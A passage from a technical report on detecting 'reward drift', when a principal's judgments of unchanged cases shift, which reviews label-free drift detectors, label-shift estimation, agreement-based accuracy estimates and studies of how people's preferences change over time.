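$$\text{no change in } P(x):\; X \perp \text{time} \qquad\qquad \text{no change in } P(y \mid x):\; Y \perp \text{time} \mid X$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) prove the second equivalence in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*.

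In world B, the date doesn't help you guess whether the next claim will be a taxi fare. But if it is one, the manager is 90% or 10% likely to approve it, depending on the date. You can test whether the state is independent of the date using only the states and their dates. To test whether the manager's answer is independent of the date given the state, you also need the manager's answers, which an agent that doesn't ask won't have.

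Hinder and colleagues add that P(y|x) can be compared between two times only for a state that can occur at both. If the manager refused the first claim anyone had made for a helicopter, that would not be evidence that the manager had changed their mind. Reward drift therefore concerns states that the agent already knew.

Hinder and colleagues show that, even with labels, no detector of changes in P(y|x) works for every possible data stream, whereas universal detectors do exist for changes in P(x).

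### Tests on data

Solozobov tested for the blind spot on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, dating from 2008 to 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default, then ran four label-free monitors on the loans from each of the next ten years.

Two of the monitors used the population stability index (PSI), a common measure in the credit industry. It sorts cases into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

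$$(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

where p is the share of cases in the bin. With one bin for taxis and one for everything else, the PSI is 0.12 in world A and exactly 0 in world B. Companies often treat 0.2 as the threshold for an alarm, so they might overlook even world A. The other two monitors tracked the entropy of the model's predictions and the distribution of its confidence.

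Solozobov altered the data in three ways and compared the monitors' readings with those on the original data:

| Change to the data | Largest rise in feature PSI | Largest rise in score PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to income, debt and credit use | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| The same noise, plus 2% to 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Only outcomes flipped, 3% to 25% of them | 0 | 0 |

Feature PSI compares the borrowers' details, and score PSI compares the model's predictions. When Solozobov flipped only the outcomes, so that some repaid loans counted as defaults and some defaults counted as repaid, none of the four monitors' readings changed at all in any of the ten years.

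The result of this experiment follows logically from its setup. The monitors use only the features and the model's predictions, and flipping the outcomes changes neither, so any result other than zero would have meant a bug. Solozobov calls the result a "structural verification" that rules out accidental leaks of the labels into the monitors. The experiment doesn't measure how often P(y|x) changes by itself in real lending, since Solozobov made the changes artificially.

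Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) make the common claim, in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, that without labels one can detect a change in P(x), or a mixture of changes in P(x) and P(y|x). This is true, but in a mixture, as in the middle row, the alarm comes entirely from the change in P(x). Solozobov's monitors gave identical readings with and without the flipped outcomes.

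The original loans also changed a great deal over the decade. At least two of the four monitors exceeded their thresholds every year, and all four exceeded them every year from 2012 onwards. A lender watching these monitors from 2013 to 2018 would have seen the same alarms whether a quarter of the outcomes had flipped or none had.

Sanderink ran a similar check on photographs and measured the monitor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random changed batch as more suspicious than a random unchanged one. With batches of 10,000 images, the monitor's AUROC was 0.955 when the images were corrupted and exactly 0.500 when only the labels changed.

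Sanderink's data on share prices are more informative, because nobody controlled what changed. A model ranked up to 100 AI-related US stocks by their expected returns, and a second model estimated how wrong each ranking was likely to be. Averages and other summaries of those error estimates separated the model's bad days from its good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index built mainly on how the stocks had performed reached 0.72, although each result took 20 trading days to arrive. The inputs also changed, so the theorem doesn't require the first score to be exactly 0.5. But the gap between the scores fits the pattern that information about outcomes helps much more than the model's own error estimates.

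In *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) reviewed 61 publications and tested seven detectors that never use labels. They found that most of the artificial data streams in standard software were unusable for these tests because they change only the rule that assigns the labels, not the inputs. They had to build two new streams in which the inputs also changed. With their best settings, five of the seven detectors caught all 30 changes in one stream, and six caught all 30 in the other.

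The benchmark also included 11 real data streams, but only one, a stream of insect data, had known change points, so only there could detectors be scored directly. D3, a version of the classifier test, had the best overall score on that stream but missed three of the five changes.

On the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to judge the detectors indirectly, by the accuracy of a classifier that restarted its learning after each alarm. That classifier received the true label of every case, so it could adapt to a new rule without the detector. Frequent alarms also tended to improve its accuracy up to a point, whether or not anything had changed. High accuracy on these streams therefore doesn't show that a detector detected a change in P(y|x).

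Hinder and colleagues report that ShapeDD, an unsupervised detector, caught between 66% and 100% of the changes in P(y|x) across six data sets. It could do this because the inputs in these test streams changed at the same moment as the labelling rule, so the result doesn't show that unlabeled data can reveal a change in the rule alone. ShapeDD also raised an average of two to four alarms per stream at points where only the inputs had changed, and its output didn't distinguish these alarms from the others.

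### Could a cleverer model work it out?

These monitors are fairly simple, and one might expect a much more intelligent agent to infer the change from clues that they miss. But the argument about histories puts no limit on the agent's intelligence, because π can be any program at all. Bayes' rule shows what even a perfect reasoner would conclude:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{changed} \mid h)}{\Pr(\text{unchanged} \mid h)} = \frac{\Pr(h \mid \text{changed})}{\Pr(h \mid \text{unchanged})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{changed})}{\Pr(\text{unchanged})}$$

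Without feedback, the history is equally probable whether or not the reward has changed, so the first fraction on the right is 1. An agent that gave the change a 5% chance before looking at the claims will still give it 5% afterwards.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, face the same problem in estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. They point out that the new labels could be anything even if the features have the same distribution as before, so any estimate needs an extra assumption. They assume that the labels and a few features may change, while the remaining features keep the same relationship to them. On real data sets with natural shifts, estimates based on this assumption had up to 66% less error than those from standard methods.

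Their assumption even fits world B, where the change affects only one category of claim. But their method infers the missing labels from the remaining features, which works only if those features differ between labels. They don't differ at the expense desk, because before day 100 the manager refused taxi fares only by mistake and was equally likely to make that mistake on any fare. Refused fares therefore looked just like approved ones, so the other details of a claim can't show which answer the manager would give now.

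An agent can still expect its knowledge to go out of date. Suppose the designer tells it that managers drop a rule like this about once every 300 days. After 30 days without an answer, the agent would estimate about a 90% chance that the taxi rule still holds, and this estimate would keep falling. That is a sensible reason to ask again, but the estimate depends only on how much time has passed, so it falls at the same rate whether or not the manager has changed their mind.

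To do better without asking, the agent needs a prior that links the reward to something it observes. A model trained on a lot of text might have learned that companies often cut travel spending when sales fall. If it also had the sales figures, a bad quarter would raise the probability it assigns to the manager having turned against taxis. But the states would then have changed along with the reward, so this would no longer be pure reward drift. The inference would also depend entirely on the assumed link. The agent would wrongly refuse taxi fares if sales fell but the manager still accepted them, and it would keep approving them if the manager turned against taxis for another reason.

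## When does a change in the reward leave traces that need no question?

A change in the reward leaves traces when something the agent observes depends on the reward or shares a cause with it. Pure reward drift excludes such links, so World B has none, but most real companies have several. For each link, we can ask what the agent would see and what it would need to know in advance to interpret what it sees correctly.

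### A cause that changes both the claims and the wishes

Suppose again that the manager turns against taxis because sales have fallen. Employees also take fewer clients to dinner, so a monitor that compares claims will detect the drop in dinner claims at about the time the reward changes. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that unsupervised drift detectors rely on this kind of coincidence. They monitor P(x) and assume that P(x) and P(y|x) often change together.

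The value of an alarm depends on how often the two change together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the manager dropped a rule this month. Suppose also that the monitor raises an alarm in 60% of months when this happens and in 10% of other months. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the probability of a dropped rule from 5% to 24%, and a month without an alarm lowers it to 2.3%.

The 60% is hard to estimate because the designer needs a record of earlier reward changes, which has to come from feedback. The agent also can't infer from an alarm about dinners that taxis are the problem, so someone still has to ask.

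The timing can also be off, since falling sales might affect the dinners weeks before they affect the manager's views. In their benchmark of drift detectors, Cerqueira and colleagues include a setting that counts an alarm as correct if it comes shortly before the official change, because an external event may come first. They set this allowance to zero in their own tests, because nothing could foreshadow changes they had inserted at random points.

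### When the label causes the features

The link is more direct when the label helps to produce the features. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of a handwritten digit. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a model that reads the digit predicts the cause from its effect. The paper calls this anticausal prediction, in contrast to causal prediction, where the features cause the label. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is also anticausal.

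In an anticausal problem, a change in how often each label occurs usually alters P(x), and we can sometimes work out the new label frequencies without feedback. Take the fraud example, where half of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones have round totals. If a share q of all claims is fraudulent, the share s of round totals is

$$s = 0.5\,q + 0.05\,(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{s - 0.05}{0.45}$$

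If s rises to 7.25%, q must be 5%. One day's 1,000 claims give only a very rough estimate of q, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. With 20 days of claims, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 points.

Lipton and colleagues use a classifier's predictions in place of the round totals. Their method works even with a biased or inaccurate classifier, because the designer can measure its error rates on old labelled cases and correct for them. But the predictions have to differ between the labels, as the round totals do. If only 5% of fraudulent claims had round totals, the denominator above would be zero. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) instead recommends calibrating the classifier's probabilities on held-out data, then alternating between estimating the label frequencies and updating each case's probability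 to match them.

All these estimates assume that P(x|y) stays fixed. As *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out, if a disease starts producing a symptom differently, doctors can't use that symptom to detect it. Similarly, fraudsters might learn to avoid round totals, so that only a quarter of their claims had one. If 5% of all claims were fraudulent, 6% would then have round totals, and the formula would give a fraud rate of 2.2%.

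A change in the manager's wishes usually doesn't show up this way, because the causation runs in the other direction. An employee files a claim, and then the manager reads it and judges it. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) writes the two directions as pairs of equations, which in this report's notation are

$$\text{causal: } x = n_x,\;\; y = f(x, n_y) \qquad\qquad \text{anticausal: } y = n_y,\;\; x = g(y, n_x)$$

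where n_x and n_y are independent random influences. Reward drift at the expense desk changes f. The equation for x doesn't contain f, so the claims can stay exactly as they were. In an anticausal problem, a change in the labels passes through g into the features.

Both f and the distribution of x can still change at the same time, as they do when sales fall. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the two are independent, so that a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. They find this plausible for a mechanism of nature that "does not care what we feed into it". But employees care which claims get paid, and they would probably soon file fewer taxi fares if the agent started refusing them. In world B the agent keeps paying, so the employees have no reason to change what they file.

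Under the independence assumption, P(x) contains no information about P(y|x), so extra unlabeled data shouldn't improve a model's predictions in causal problems, though it may in anticausal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this by sorting published results by the direction of causation. Among 31 regression data sets, unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven that they judged anticausal (p = 0.016) and made little difference in the nine that they judged causal (p = 0.65). The sorting was subjective and the samples were small, so these results support the assumption only modestly. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results in language processing.

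Some rewards are partly anticausal, because the person whose wishes determine the reward also writes the state. For example, a user who wants short answers is more likely to put the word "briefly" in a request to an AI assistant. If the share of requests with that word doubles, more users probably want short answers, including some who didn't say so.

A state can also include both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies this case and finds that the effects can make unlabeled data useful. If the claim form had a box that the manager ticked after reading the claim, the tick would be an effect of the manager's judgment. An agent that saw the ticks could notice world B without asking.

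### Estimating errors from agreement

Another group of methods estimates how often models are wrong by looking at how often they agree. Suppose three models each output +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse". Assume that each is equally accurate on both kinds of claim and that, given the right answer, they make their mistakes independently. Let a_i be twice the accuracy of model i, minus 1, so that a perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. The average product of two models' outputs, c_ij, is then a_i a_j, and we can calculate it without knowing any right answers. Combining the three pairs gives

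$$a_1^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

For example, suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of claims, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² is 0.64 and a₁ is 0.8. Model 1 is therefore right 90% of the time. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses this kind of product structure to estimate the accuracies of many classifiers at once.

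But a₁ could also be −0.8, which would mean that model 1 is right only 10% of the time, and the agreement rates would be the same. We can rule out this second answer only by assuming that the models are mostly right, but we were trying to find out whether they still are.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016) runs into the same ambiguity in a more general setting. It assumes three "views" of each case that are independent once you know the label. At the expense desk, these might be the receipt, the employee's note and the bank record. The method can recover the model's errors from these views, except that it can't tell which label is which, so it calculates the error under every possible naming of the labels and reports the lowest, called the "optimistic risk". If the manager swapped all approvals and refusals, the optimistic risk would stay low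 even though nearly every decision was wrong.

The method also fails in World B, which is less extreme because only taxis change. Like the ensemble of ten models, these three still agree about taxis, so their estimated accuracies stay the same. But they are now wrong on the same fares, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses logical constraints between several classification tasks to estimate accuracy without labels. If one model labels a claim a taxi fare and another labels it a hotel bill, at least one is wrong. On four real data sets, the estimates came within a few percent of the true values. But these constraints expose only contradictions, and approving a taxi fare that the manager now dislikes doesn't contradict anything.

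*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies the Hui–Walter method, which epidemiologists use to assess diagnostic tests when there is no perfect test for comparison. In its basic form, two tests are given to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population provides three independent frequencies, which gives six equations for six unknowns: the disease rate in each population and two error rates for each test. The method works only if each test has the same error rates in both populations. If we used the claims before and after day 100 as the two populations, we would be assuming that the agent's error rate hadn't changed.

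### Detectors that promise concept drift without labels

Several methods are meant to go beyond testing for covariate shift and detect changes that hurt the model, and in some cases changes in P(y|x) itself, without labels.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, propose to track P(y|x) "vicariously" by counting the cases about which a classifier is unsure. For a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, these are the cases with

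$$|w \cdot x + b| \le 1$$

The share of cases in this band is the margin density, which gives MD3 its name. When the margin density moves too far from its usual value, MD3 raises an alarm, and the next batch of cases is labeled to check whether accuracy has dropped. Since w and b are fixed after training, the alarm depends only on x.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on six data sets by swapping values among the most informative quarter of the features, and it detected the change in all six. When they swapped values among the least informative quarter instead, MD3 raised no alarms, while a detector that compared the raw features raised at least one on every data set. So MD3 is good at picking out the covariate shifts that are likely to hurt the classifier, but it can miss some of them. In one artificial example, all the inputs moved away from the uncertain band, and the error rate rose by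 50 percentage points while the margin density changed by only 5.

Suppose the expense desk's classifier is confident about every taxi fare and uncertain about 10% of other claims. In world A, the margin density falls from 9.5% to 8.5%, about as much as it might vary from day to day, so MD3 would probably, and correctly, not flag the shift. In world B, the margin density stays at 9.5%, so MD3 would not flag that change either.

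In *STUDD*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2021) train a student model to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. They then monitor how often the two disagree, hoping that a change in the data will disrupt the imitation. They state that the method can use only P(x).

STUDD was tested on 19 data streams, with accuracy measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. On a stream of insect recordings with an artificial change in the features, STUDD scored 0.79, as high as a detector that had every true label, while a model that was never updated scored 0.56. On a stream of bicycle rentals, STUDD missed the changes and scored 0.02, compared with 0.31 for the detector with labels. Averaged over all the streams, STUDD ranked below every method that used labels to detect drift, even one that received only half of them after a delay. However, it triggered less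 retraining and so needed fewer labels.

Cerqueira and colleagues' later benchmark allows a cleaner comparison because they inserted four known kinds of change into seven real data sets. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of changes it detected. The table gives the scores for sudden changes. ABCD(X) monitors the inputs, and SEED monitors the classifier's actual errors.

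| Change | ABCD(X) | STUDD | SEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features rearranged | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Cases with high values of one feature removed | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| One class made rarer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| One class relabelled, inputs unchanged | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The last row is the closest to reward drift. STUDD's 0.11 there is not a clear counterexample, because the classifier in this experiment kept learning from the true label of every case. The relabelling could therefore change the teacher and, through it, the rate of disagreement. Some of the hits may also have been false alarms that happened to come at the right time.

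Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the zeros in the last two rows to ABCD(X) having no access to the labels. That explains why it missed the relabelling. But making a class rarer also changes the mix of inputs, as in the fraud example, so a more sensitive detector might have detected that change. ABCD(X) also nearly always missed the removal of cases with high values, which is plainly a change in P(x).

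Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. They use old labelled cases to choose a threshold on the predicted error that separates most large errors from small ones. They then track the share of new cases above the threshold and raise an alarm if it rises significantly. The error model doesn't have to be very accurate, since it only needs to rank cases roughly by the size of their error.

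They prove a limit on false alarms, assuming that the share of cases flagged by mistake doesn't rise. This assumption holds in world B because the error model learned that decisions on taxis are nearly always right, so it doesn't flag them before or after day 100. But the problem in world B is a missed change, which a limit on false alarms doesn't address.

Most of their tests increased the share of cases that the first model handled badly. In one, they showed a classifier of celebrity photographs more and more blond men, a group it did poorly on. This is harmful covariate shift, and the method detects it well. Across four data sets with thousands of artificial shifts, it caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false.

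In a harder test on US census data, they trained models to predict who earned over $50,000 in one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and to years up to 2018. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts. The link between people's details and their income probably also differs between states, and an error model trained in one state can't account for that, which may explain some of the misses.

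In *Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Shmakov, Rajak and colleagues propose a "hindsight approximate reward" for agents that act, to be used when feedback is late or missing. They report that it helps to detect a range of changes in simulated control tasks. Because they calculate it from states and actions alone, it could reflect a change in how the environment responds to the agent, but not pure reward drift.

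### Corrections, complaints and silence

People also give feedback that nobody asked for. The manager might reverse a payment, complain about the taxi bill, or refuse taxi fares on the claims they still handle personally. This behaviour depends on the reward, so if the agent can see any of it, the drift isn't pure.

A few corrections can be enough to reveal a probable change in the reward. Suppose the manager happens to look at a taxi fare and reverses the agent's approval. If such corrections are as reliable as the manager's answers to questions, they are nine times as likely when the manager has turned against taxis as when the manager has not. One correction raises the probability of a change from 5% to 32%, and a second raises it to 81%.

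An agent can also learn from watching people do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they act to get what they want. Most versions assume that the reward never changes. Hughes, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring Non-Stationary Human Preferences for Human-Agent Teams*, drop that assumption. Their method estimates a person's preferences from short windows of behaviour and updates the estimate after each window. If the new estimate is very different from the old one, the method registers a change in the person's intent. In simulation, it tracked both gradual and sudden changes, and a robot could use the results to improve its team's performance.

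This suits a robot that works beside a person on the same job. It works less well for the expense desk, where the manager has handed the job over, so the more claims the agent handles, the fewer of the manager's decisions it can watch.

Designers may be tempted to treat silence as approval. How much silence tells the agent depends on how likely someone is to notice a mistake and report it. Suppose the agent starts with a 5% estimate that the manager has changed their mind, then pays 1,500 taxi fares in 30 days without a complaint:

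| Chance that someone reports a wrongly paid fare | Chance of 30 silent days if the manager has changed | Agent's estimate after 30 silent days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | less than 1 in a million | almost 0 |

The agent can't tell from the lack of reports which row it is in. If nobody checks the payments but the designer assumed that people report one mistake in 100, the agent will become almost certain that a rule the manager has dropped still applies.

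Complaints are also biased. Employees have a reason to complain when the agent wrongly refuses a claim, but not when it wrongly pays a taxi fare. All the new mistakes in world B are wrong payments, so the people best placed to notice them are the least likely to mention them. Employees also complain about refusals that the manager agrees with. An agent that learned from complaints alone would therefore approve more and more claims, whatever the manager wanted. Planned questions avoid this problem because the agent or its overseer chooses which cases to ask about.

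### A memo to staff

So far, the manager in world B has kept the new rule private. Suppose instead that on day 100 they send a memo: from today, please take public transport instead of taxis. Let m be 1 if the memo is in force and 0 if it isn't. For taxi fares, the manager's answers follow a rule that never changes:

| | P(approve \| taxi, m) |
|---|---|
| No memo (m = 0) | 90% |
| Memo in force (m = 1) | 10% |

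An agent that sees only the claim gets an average of the two rows, weighted by how likely the memo is to be in force at time t:

$$P_t(y \mid x) = \sum_m P(y \mid x, m)\,P_t(m \mid x)$$

All the weight is on the first row before day 100 and on the second row from then on. To this agent, P(y|x) has changed and the reward has drifted. If we add the memo to the state, P(y|x,m) is the same every day and only the frequency of m = 1 has changed, which is covariate shift. Both descriptions are of the same manager, employees and claims.

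Whether a change counts as reward drift therefore depends on what the state includes. Schölkopf and colleagues make the same point in causal terms, noting that an unobserved influence can switch between arbitrarily different mechanisms. Here the memo is that influence, and the agent can detect the change only if it can observe the memo.

Suppose the claims system shows the agent a marker on each claim when a memo is in force, but not the memo's text. On day 100, a novelty detector will flag every taxi fare, hotel bill and train ticket, because the agent has never seen any of them with the marker. The agent would have to ask about each category to find out which rule had changed. If it can read and understand the text, it can stop approving taxis at once, and the memo serves as feedback on thousands of future claims.

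If the memo reaches the employees but not the agent, it becomes a common cause, like the fall in sales. Suppose most employees obey and the number of taxi fares drops from 50 a day to 20. That is more than four standard deviations below normal, so a monitor would raise an alarm on the first day. But the count would drop in the same way if a new bus route opened and the manager still had no objection to taxis. If the memo caused the drop, an agent that treats the alarm as ordinary covariate shift will keep its old rule and wrongly pay the 20 fares that still come in each day.

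A designer could turn any reward drift into covariate shift by adding the date to the state. P(y|x,date) can't change over time, since each date occurs only once. But every claim would then be new, so a novelty detector that used the date would flag all 1,000 claims every day. Ignoring the date would put the detector back in world B. The designer needs a variable that changes when the manager's wishes change and rarely at other times. The version number of the travel policy might work, as long as the manager updates the policy whenever they change their mind.

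## How often do people judge the same case differently later, and is it change or noise?

World B assumes that a manager can come to judge the same taxi fare differently. Researchers can test this directly by showing people the same cases again. The few who have tried it found that people often answer differently the second time, but it is hard to say how many of the new answers reflect a new view.

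### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. The study had five sessions about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons and lasting about 22 minutes. Of the people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions.

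Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions judged each one ten times. Keswani and colleagues shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the two patients so that people would not recognise the repeats.

Their measure of consistency is response stability:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their usual answer to the case}}{\text{times the person saw the case}}$$

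On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were most consistent on the two cases where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four cases, equal numbers of features favoured each patient, and people changed their answers significantly more often.

Six cases can't show whether someone's whole way of deciding has changed. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate logistic model to each person's 60 answers from each session. The model gives every feature a weight and predicts the choice from the weighted differences between the patients. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random comparisons and calculated how often the models agreed, corrected for chance:

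$$\text{MS} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, this model stability is 0.70.

Model stability fell as the gap between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (Spearman's ρ = −0.12). This fall is better evidence of real change than the overall level of stability. Each model has eight weights fitted to only 60 answers, so even a person who never changed would get somewhat different models in different sessions. But that imprecision should be about the same whether the sessions are two days apart or eight.

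They also report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total change in feature importance among the least stable people. This is weaker evidence of change than it looks, because the total is a running sum of squared differences, which would rise from one session to the next even if the differences were pure noise.

Less stable participants were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which left 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. A neural network trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. A GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on everyone's answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse than the individual networks for every group.

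People who answer at random are also hard to predict, so these gaps aren't evidence of drift by themselves. A better sign of drift is a model that gets worse as its training data age. Keswani and colleagues trained models on each of the first four sessions in turn and tested them on later ones. In the unstable group, errors grew significantly with time in three of the four tests. The growth was modest. For models trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of comparisons since training raised the error by at most about three percentage points.

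### How much of this is noise?

People whose values never change can still give different answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Keswani and colleagues use to measure how difficult a case is, a person gives each patient a score and chooses the first patient with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

where d is the first patient's score minus the second's. When d is 2.75, the person picks the lower-scoring patient 6% of the time. When d is 1.39, they do so 20% of the time. Halving the difference between two patients is therefore enough to produce the whole range from 6% to 20%, with the same values throughout.

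Keswani and colleagues found that people were less consistent on cases that were difficult by this measure, when they used more features, and when they took longer to answer. They conclude that the changes are more than random noise and relate to how people think about the case. That seems right, but people with fixed values who choose noisily would also change their answers more often on difficult cases, so this pattern doesn't show that anyone's view has changed.

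The two showings within each session come at most about 22 minutes apart. Few people will revise their views on kidney allocation in that time, so nearly all the disagreement between the two answers must be noise. If answers from different sessions disagree no more often than this, there is no sign of lasting change. But Keswani and colleagues pool both kinds of repeat in their stability score and don't report a separate rate for repeats within a session, so we can't divide the 6% to 20% into change and noise.

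The experiment also lasted only days, and the participants were laypeople judging invented patients. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

### What studies of AI users add

Noise can be large even when people judge the same thing twice within minutes. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four AI models side by side, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the models. The top-rated model and the top-ranked model were the same only 68.8% of the time. Ties and the different formats may explain some of the mismatch, but hardly any of it can be a lasting change of mind.

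The same people had written down in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. When they saw their statements again in 2025, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made edits, mostly small ones. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. General preferences can apparently last for years while habits change quickly. But people may be inclined to endorse their own words, and someone could still want honest, concise answers in general while judging a particular answer differently than before.

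In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) measured more specific preferences. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys in which they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food or work habits, on a seven-point scale. In each survey they also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. Li and colleagues counted a change when two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points, which happened after 17.5% of 470 events.

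Three points is a big move on a seven-point scale, but the 17.5% figure is not corrected for noise. If carelessness alone moved 13% of ratings that far, independently of each other, about 18% of events would meet the criterion without any real change. Researchers could estimate the noise from the 52 ratings that people gave in every survey. Repeated ratings could also show which changes last. A rating that goes from 2 to 6 and stays there is better evidence of a new preference than one that returns to 2.

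Li and colleagues used these results to build a test for AI models. Simulated users mention a life event that has changed their preferences, but not what they now prefer. All 25 models in the test chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. So a direct statement can help a lot, even when the conversation already contains evidence of the change.

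Using an AI can change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. In the short experiments, participants made this choice right after the conversation, so the effect might have been brief. To look for lasting changes, the researchers also ran a month-long experiment with OpenAI and randomly assigned people to discuss personal issues, other issues or anything they liked with an AI.

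A later rating can also change because the person has learned more about the case. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a browser tool that collects ratings of AI answers immediately and again later, when people may have seen the consequences. Someone who liked a piece of advice and then watched it fail may rate it lower, even though they still want the same thing from advice. The trial had eight participants over two weeks, too few to estimate how often this happens. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals can change considerably over months and that most metrics for language models don't account for this, but it doesn't give a rate either.

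### Changes in P(y|x) in other data

Researchers have also compared how often P(x) and P(y|x) differ between standard data sets. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that differences in P(y|x) are prevalent in tabular data, such as tables of people's ages, jobs and incomes, while differences in P(x) dominate in other kinds of data. The survey attributes the differences in P(y|x) to tables often leaving out variables that matter, much as the expense agent may not see the manager's memo.

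*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 natural shifts between places in three tabular data sets, one of which concerns income. These shifts show that the same recorded details can go with different outcomes in different populations. They don't show that anyone changed their mind, since income is a fact about a person rather than someone's judgment.

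Limited evidence suggests that lasting reward drift occurs even when the cases don't change. People clearly give different answers to the same case at different times, and some of their preferences probably change within weeks. To estimate how often preferences change, researchers would have to separate lasting changes from noise.

### Telling a changed mind from a careless answer

Suppose the manager judges the same claim several times before day 100 and several times after it. Let p be the chance that they answer "approve" before and q the chance after. If the answers are independent, one from each period will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two answers from before disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from after with probability 2q(1 − q). Now subtract the average of these two noise rates from the disagreement between periods:

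$$\big[p(1-q) + q(1-p)\big] - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

If the manager's answers follow the same pattern as before, the result is zero, however noisy they are. For taxi fares, where p is 90%, the numbers are:

| | Approval rate after day 100 | Disagreement between two answers from after day 100 | Disagreement between an old and a new answer | Excess, (p − q)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
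| World B | 10% | 18% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Tired manager (20% slips) | 80% | 32% | 26% | 0.01 |

In world A the number of taxi fares triples, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because the manager judges the same claims as before. The tired manager's new answers differ from each other more often (32%) than from the old ones (26%).

The excess measures a change in the manager's answers, which may not be a change in what the manager wants. If the manager began approving only half of the taxi fares, the excess would be 0.16 whether they were undecided about taxis or had stopped reading the claims. Their answers about hotel bills would help distinguish the two explanations, since a manager who has stopped reading will make mistakes on those too.

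The calculation also assumes that the manager doesn't remember earlier answers. If they recognise a claim from the same morning and repeat what they said, the noise baseline will be too low and the drift will look too large. Shuffling the details, as in the kidney experiment, reduces this risk. The designer could instead use matched claims, such as two taxi fares for similar trips at similar prices, but then some of the disagreement may come from differences between them.

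With enough ordinary answers from both periods, we can also separate the two kinds of change without repeating any case. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, use the fact that the KL divergence between old and new data splits into two parts:

$$\text{KL}_{X,Y} = \text{KL}_X + \text{KL}_{Y \mid X}$$

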